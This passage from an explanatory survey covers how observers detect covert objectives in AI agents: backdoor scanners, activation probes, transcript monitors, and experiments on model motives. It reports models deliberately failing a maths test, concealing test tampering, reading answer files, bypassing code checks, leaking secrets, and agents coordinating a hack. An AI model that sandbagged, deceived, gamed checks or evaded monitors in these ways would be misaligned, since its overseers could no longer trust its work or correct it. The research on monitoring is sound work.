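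They ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. A sleeper agent triggered by a literal code word scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because an arbitrary code word has few related subjects. The researchers had made sure that the set included some prompts close to the triggers, and an investigator's own prompts might not be as close.

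Another scanner, from Microsoft, tries to reconstruct the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with a hidden fixed response and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

### Probes and transcript monitors

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared probes on activations with monitors that read only the transcript. The agents worked on computer tasks, and some were also prompted to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers asked the agent whether it had done anything the user had not asked for, and the probe read the agent's activations as it answered. The monitors were language models that saw the agent's actions and messages but not its written reasoning.

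| Set of tasks | Best probe (AUROC) | Best transcript monitor (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The transcript was therefore nearly as informative as the activations once an agent had started its side task. The gap widens if the observer can tolerate few false alarms. With thresholds that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught between 25 and 28 percentage points more of the later steps in sabotaged runs than the transcript monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues set these thresholds on the test data, so both detectors might do worse in practice. Probes also need much less compute than the monitor.

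The advantage of internal access is clearest when the transcript contains no evidence of lying. The researchers asked models with trained hidden goals about those goals, and also about goals they did not have. Two models could deny the same goal in the same way, one lying and the other telling the truth, and a reader could not tell which was which from the transcripts. In one such comparison, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.63 for the worst.

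An earlier study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), had much less encouraging results. Detectors using activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85% when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 50% to 65% on models trained to lie about a hidden behaviour (chance is 50%). A judge that read the trained models' written reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

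Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of their eight models from that study, so their better results probably come partly from their larger training set of 163,000 transcripts and more complex probes. But they also kept only the lies that a monitor reading the models' written reasoning had recognised as lies, which may have removed the hardest cases. It is still unclear how well probes detect trained deception.

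The eighth model had a trigger. It steered customers towards renting computers from a fictional company called Bird Labs only if its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer. When it denied this goal to an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 2% of honest denials. At the same false positive rate, the probe caught 2% of the model's denials to customers on the free tier, which is no better than flagging at random.

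Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free-tier customer, in which case a probe would have no lie to detect. An owner who examined the shop's agents only once, before deploying them, could therefore miss a sleeper agent even with full access to its activations. A probe that ran throughout the agent's work would at least be reading its activations when the trigger appeared.

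## Innocent explanations for a suspicious trace

A pattern in a trace can be too strong to be due to chance and still have an innocent cause. Before treating it as evidence of a covert objective, an observer needs to know how often the pattern appears when no agent has one. Economists have argued over this question in American college basketball.

### Favourites that win by too little

Bookmakers offer bets on whether the favourite will win by more than a set number of points, called the spread. If a team favoured by 14 points wins by only 10, people who bet on it lose. A gambler can therefore bet against the favourite and bribe its players to keep the margin small, a fraud called point shaving. Players may find this easier to accept than losing on purpose, since their team still wins.

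In *Point Shaving* (2006), the economist Justin Wolfers looked for signs of the practice in game scores. If honest margins fell evenly on both sides of the spread, a team favoured by 14 points would win by 1 to 13 points about as often as by 15 to 27. Wolfers found that strong favourites fell just short of beating the spread more often than this would predict, and inferred that fixing was widespread.

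Bernhardt and Heston (2010), in *Point Shaving in College Basketball*, found the same pattern in games where fixing was implausible. Honest teams can produce it because a team that is 20 points ahead with five minutes left gains little by extending its lead, so it can rest its best players and run down the clock. Some games may still have been fixed, but the scores are no longer good evidence of how many. Researchers were still publishing on the question in 2024.

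Wolfers relied on symmetry to judge what honest scores look like, and it was a poor guide. A good control group shares every innocent cause of the pattern and lacks only the suspected one. Heron and Lie's evidence on backdated stock options is stronger because they could compare grants reported promptly with grants reported late.

Suppose one agent in the online shop handles urgent repairs and makes most of its login edits late at night. The owner should compare it with other agents that handle urgent repairs rather than with the team's average, which includes agents that have no reason to work at that hour.

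### Runs that differ only in a secret

With AI agents, an observer can create a much closer control group by running the same task twice and changing one thing. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) used this method to test whether private information affects agents' behaviour even when they don't disclose it. Teams of language-model agents worked on tasks in business, finance, healthcare and law. Each task had two versions that differed only in one private value, such as 63,000 in one and 75,267 in the other.

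The researchers found 244 pairs of runs in which neither team disclosed the value. They described each run by 33 features, such as counts of tool calls, none of which included the value. They then trained a classifier to tell the first version from the second. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Turns observed | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% |
| 3 | 53.1% |
| 5 | 56.6% |
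| 10 | 53.7% |
| 20 | 50.0% |

The peak at five turns was nearly 13 standard deviations above the results with shuffled labels, so it was not luck. However, Ogundoyin and Ikram always generated the first version before the second. Any difference caused by that order would help the classifier, even if the secret had no effect. Several of the strongest features also leaned towards one version, although the choice of which value went first was arbitrary. The researchers concluded that the signal came from how they built the data. They say a definitive test would randomise the order or repeat each run several times.

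Repeating runs matters because agents' behaviour varies even when the settings stay the same. When the researchers repeated runs this way in another part of the study, only 84% of the recorded events were identical. A difference between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that a secret caused it.

The test could also miss real effects. The classifier relied on differences that ran in the same direction across tasks, but a high salary might make an agent more careful in one task and less careful in another. The near-chance results show that these secrets had no consistent effect on these 33 features across tasks, not that they had no effect on behaviour.

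The features contained plenty of information about the task. When Ogundoyin and Ikram trained a classifier to distinguish true pairs from runs of different tasks, it was right between 71% and 87% of the time. An agent's assigned task may affect its log far more than any objective it is hiding.

### Suspicion created by the reader

Sometimes the observer misreads a log that contains nothing unusual. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for cases where someone could work out a private value from messages that did not contain it. A model judge reported 550 such cases among 179,098 candidates. The researchers checked all 550 by hand and rejected every one. In 60 of them, an agent already had the full value, so there was nothing to work out. The judge wrongly flagged only 0.3% of the candidates, but even a low error rate produces only false alarms when there are no real cases to find.

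A model that judges an agent's actions can also mistake their tone. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a model that reads a simulator's log and decides what each of an agent's actions meant. In a check of 30 logs, five of its verdicts were disputed, and in three of those it had counted an agent's polite request as a threat.

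### When the observer chooses the options

Another study seems to contradict the result from matched pairs. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) reconstructed users' private questions from the web pages their agents chose to open.

In one example, a user asks why influenza can be more severe than COVID-19 in children. While researching this, the agent reaches the observer's website, which offers links on clinical outcomes and biological mechanisms. The agent picks mechanisms, then on the next page picks immune response over how the disease develops. The observer never sees the question but learns from these two choices what part of it is about.

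Across 500 questions from StackExchange, the method recovered the concepts in the user's question with an average F1 score of 0.89, using about 6.5 rounds of links per question. In a separate test with four possible topics, the agent's choice of link identified the right topic in 93.8% of the trials that produced a response, compared with 58.6% for the timing of its requests.

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of secret. An agent that has to explain immune responses in children needs to read about immune responses, but an agent can process a salary of 63,000 in the same steps as one of 75,267. Ogundoyin and Ikram also deliberately left content out of their features, whereas Liang and colleagues recorded what each choice was about. When Liang and colleagues made the agents' page requests independent of the private question, the F1 score fell to 0.39, which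 suggests that most of the information came from the choice of pages.

The observer in the web study also probed by offering options that would divide the remaining possibilities, and it used each answer to design the next set. A passive observer has to wait for such choices to arise.

A covert objective resembles the user's question when the agent is acting on it, and the salary when it isn't. But the questions Liang and colleagues recovered were the agents' assigned tasks. If the shop's owner learned this way that an agent was researching how to get past login checks, the owner would know the topic but not whether a colleague had asked the agent to test the login page.

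### An outlier with a different model inside

An agent may also stand out because it runs on a different model from the others. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified an agent's underlying model from how it used tools. They asked the agent to copy awkward strings exactly into a tool's input. If the tool rejected the result, they recorded how the agent tried to repair it.

The six candidates were GPT-4o and five smaller or open-weight models, all now old. The five had instructions to claim to be GPT-4o. With one string, the method picked the right model 65.2% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. With 50 strings, it was right 96.0% of the time. The order of the repairs mattered, since a version that only counted each type of repair reached 77.0%. For instance, the smaller of two Llama models tended to get stuck repeating local corrections, while the larger one was more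 likely to rewrite the input successfully.

Suppose nine of the shop's agents run on one model and the tenth runs on another. Tests for finding an odd agent would likely flag the tenth, because its distribution of actions really is different. A longer log would only make the observer more confident in the accusation. Zhao and colleagues chose strings to bring out the differences between models, so each action in an ordinary log would probably reveal less than one of their strings, but the log would contain many more actions.

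Agents running the same model can behave very differently when different software coordinates them. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran one model on the same 485 tasks in eight agent frameworks, the programs that pass messages and tool results between agents. Private values leaked to unauthorised places at a rate of 43.4% in AutoGen and 0.3% in Google ADK. An observer who treats careless handling of private data as a sign of sabotage might instead be detecting the supplier's choice of framework.

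An agent can look unusual simply because its model, framework or job differs from those of other agents, so it is better to compare it with agents that share all three, or with its own earlier log. These comparisons are not always possible. Agents from different suppliers may have no match, and an agent's behaviour can change overnight because its supplier has updated the model. The log should at least record each agent's model, framework and job, along with any model updates, so that the owner can check whether a change in behaviour coincided with an update.

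### Information missing from the log

The record may omit an agent's good reason for an action. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors choose treatment A for the 25% of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B for everyone else. Each choice is correct, but the dataset does not include blood pressure.

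An analyst using standard inverse reinforcement learning would see apparently identical patients receiving different treatments, and might conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. The data fit equally well with doctors who are always right and know something the analyst does not. The choice between these explanations depends on whether the analyst trusts the records or the doctors more. Collecting more records that omit the same information would not resolve this ambiguity, which adds to the problem that many reward functions can fit a single policy.

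Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are competent and ask how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit one reward function to all the recorded cases, using only the information in the data.
2. Keep that function fixed and find the smallest adjustments to the rewards in each case that would make the recorded actions look close to optimal.

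In symbols, the reward in case n becomes

r(x, a) + Σ κ(x, μₖ) zₙ(k, a)

where x is the recorded state and a is the action. Each μₖ is a reference point among the possible states, and κ is larger the closer x is to that point. The numbers zₙ say how much extra reward each action gets near each point in case n. The method makes the sum of their absolute values as small as possible, and the result indicates the least amount of missing information needed to explain the behaviour. The fixed form of κ prevents a trick in which the numbers shrink while some other part of the formula grows to compensate.

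The method was tested on simulated navigation, a cancer treatment simulator and intensive care records. The adjustments grew in proportion to how much information was missing, and leaving out unimportant information had little effect. The adjustments could also separate cases by the hidden circumstances behind them, although the method cannot recover the missing information itself.

An extra reward for certain actions in certain cases also describes a covert objective, so an observer can't easily use it to identify a covert agent. If an agent in the shop opens the login code on a quarter of mornings for no recorded reason, the method would find an adjustment that explains this, but the observer couldn't tell from it whether the agent had a secret goal or was responding to an unrecorded email.

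The owner can look for the email in the inbox that only this agent reads. If customer complaints about the login page arrived on exactly those mornings, the behaviour has an ordinary explanation. A large adjustment is therefore most useful for showing where to look for missing records before accusing anyone.

### Why a model took an alarming action

Sometimes a trace clearly shows that an agent did something harmful but not why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026) distinguishes misalignment, where an AI system knowingly violates the user's intent, from a mistake, where it causes harm without realising. It lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results to replace damaging stories about Anthropic, apparently because it took the stories for an attempt to override its instructions.

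A single trace is rarely enough to distinguish a covert objective from an innocent explanation. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a formal method for gathering more evidence. The method scores how strongly an agent's behaviour favoured a given outcome and how much influence the agent had over that outcome. If the recorded trace is inconclusive, the method generates batches of similar scenarios and analyses the agent in those too, until the evidence is sufficient or it reaches a set limit.

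In *Why did my model do that?*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to investigating language models. They read the model's written reasoning for possible motives, then changed one part of the situation and ran it again many times. Each possible motive implies that certain changes should alter the model's behaviour. The table shows one revealing change for each of their four cases.

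| Behaviour | Change | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 does badly on a maths test on purpose | Make clear that the user does not want this | 60.5% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 conceals tampering with a test | Attribute the tampering to an employee instead of an earlier copy of R1 | 46.9% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 discloses a company's secret in an email to investors | Remove the ethical problem | 65% | 35% |
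| Kimi K2 Thinking reads a file containing the answer | Make the legitimate method reliable | 76.8% | 8.1% |

In the maths test, R1 read a document stating that if it scored above 50%, the developers would not deploy it and would erase its knowledge of arithmetic. Its low scores looked like self-protection, but its reasoning suggested that it had taken the document as an instruction to fail. So the researchers moved the passage into a list of past edits, with a note that the policy still applied but that models were not supposed to see it. R1 still had the same reason to protect itself, yet it almost stopped failing, which confusion explains much better than self-protection does.

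The tampering case had a different result. R1 found a note in which an earlier copy of itself admitted to making a test too easy, so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious, and counted "no" as deception. R1 had understood the question, because when the note said the earlier copy had tampered for fun, it answered "no" in only one of 86 runs. It also did not trust its own notes more than others, since it expressed doubt about notes at similar rates whoever had written them. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues concluded that R1 was deceiving people to be consistent with its earlier self. The deception was intentional, but an observer who knew only that R1 had lied would probably have guessed another motive.

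When an agent has several motives, some can mask the effect of others, as happened with the investors' email. The secret was that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Changing the client's location to Sweden lowered the disclosure rate only from 65% to 59%, so an investigator who tested one factor at a time would have concluded that the country hardly mattered. After the researchers had removed several other reasons to disclose, the same change lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

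The models' own explanations were only partly helpful. Kimi K2.5 mentioned protecting investors in every justification and ethics in only 84% of them, although removing the ethical problem had the largest effect on what it did. In the answer-file case, Kimi K2 Thinking called its own cheating legitimate about 80% of the time when asked afterwards, but never did so when asked about someone else doing the same thing. This suggests that it could recognise the rule and was making excuses.

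But the setting may have misled the model. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026), a companion post by the same researchers, points out that a real test would be unlikely to reveal in its own code where its answer is. A model might reasonably think the file was part of the puzzle.

### Disputed and unfinished cases

OpenAI's o3 also deliberately did badly on the maths test in 31.6% of runs, and the clarifications reduced this to zero. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues first wrote that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour. Bronson Schoen, who had worked on an earlier and larger study of o3, disagreed in the comments on *Why did my model do that?* The earlier study had found that o3 did badly on purpose when a good score would affect its deployment or abilities, but not when it would have other kinds of consequences. The same pattern appeared with some prompts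 that never mentioned deployment, so the wording that had confused R1 could not be the whole explanation.

Schoen also objected that some combination of changes will nearly always make bad behaviour disappear, even in a model trained to behave badly, so its disappearance doesn't prove that the model was confused. The researchers replied that they had designed their changes to clear up R1's confusion and applied them to o3 without adjustment, so they had not searched for changes that worked on o3. They withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, calling that explanation consistent with the evidence but far from conclusive. Schoen claimed only that avoiding the consequences accounts for at least part of what o3 did. The argument is difficult to settle partly because the researchers could not read o3's full reasoning.

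The follow-up paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), reports another case that remains partly unresolved. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and commit a file, but old errors in the code blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which is consistent with avoiding effort. When asked what someone else should do, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had not misunderstood the task.

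The researchers then tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting a model that knew this to choose a narrow review. Kimi never chose a narrow review more often after taking the shortcut. This is weak evidence of innocence, because Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take the shortcut but not to hide it.

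A pattern across many situations can be more informative than one incident. *Why do models task game* (2026) studies models that try to get credit for a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro did this depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. A crude habit would not be so sensitive to the chance of getting caught.

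These investigations require much more than an action log. The researchers read the models' reasoning and could repeat each situation hundreds of times. To do the same, the shop's owner would need a copy of the agent and a snapshot of Thursday's code. If the agent had been using live outside services, the owner might not be able to recreate the conditions.

In one such case, in 2026, agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two members of the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. They reported on it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

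*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments to learn more about the model's motive. One would train the model on invented documents about a new law, under which hacking another company leads to an investigation of the model and possibly its deletion. If the model then stopped hacking, it might be protecting itself. But the model would also learn from the documents that society had decided to punish such hacking, and if it had not realised its behaviour was unwanted, it might stop simply because it now knew.
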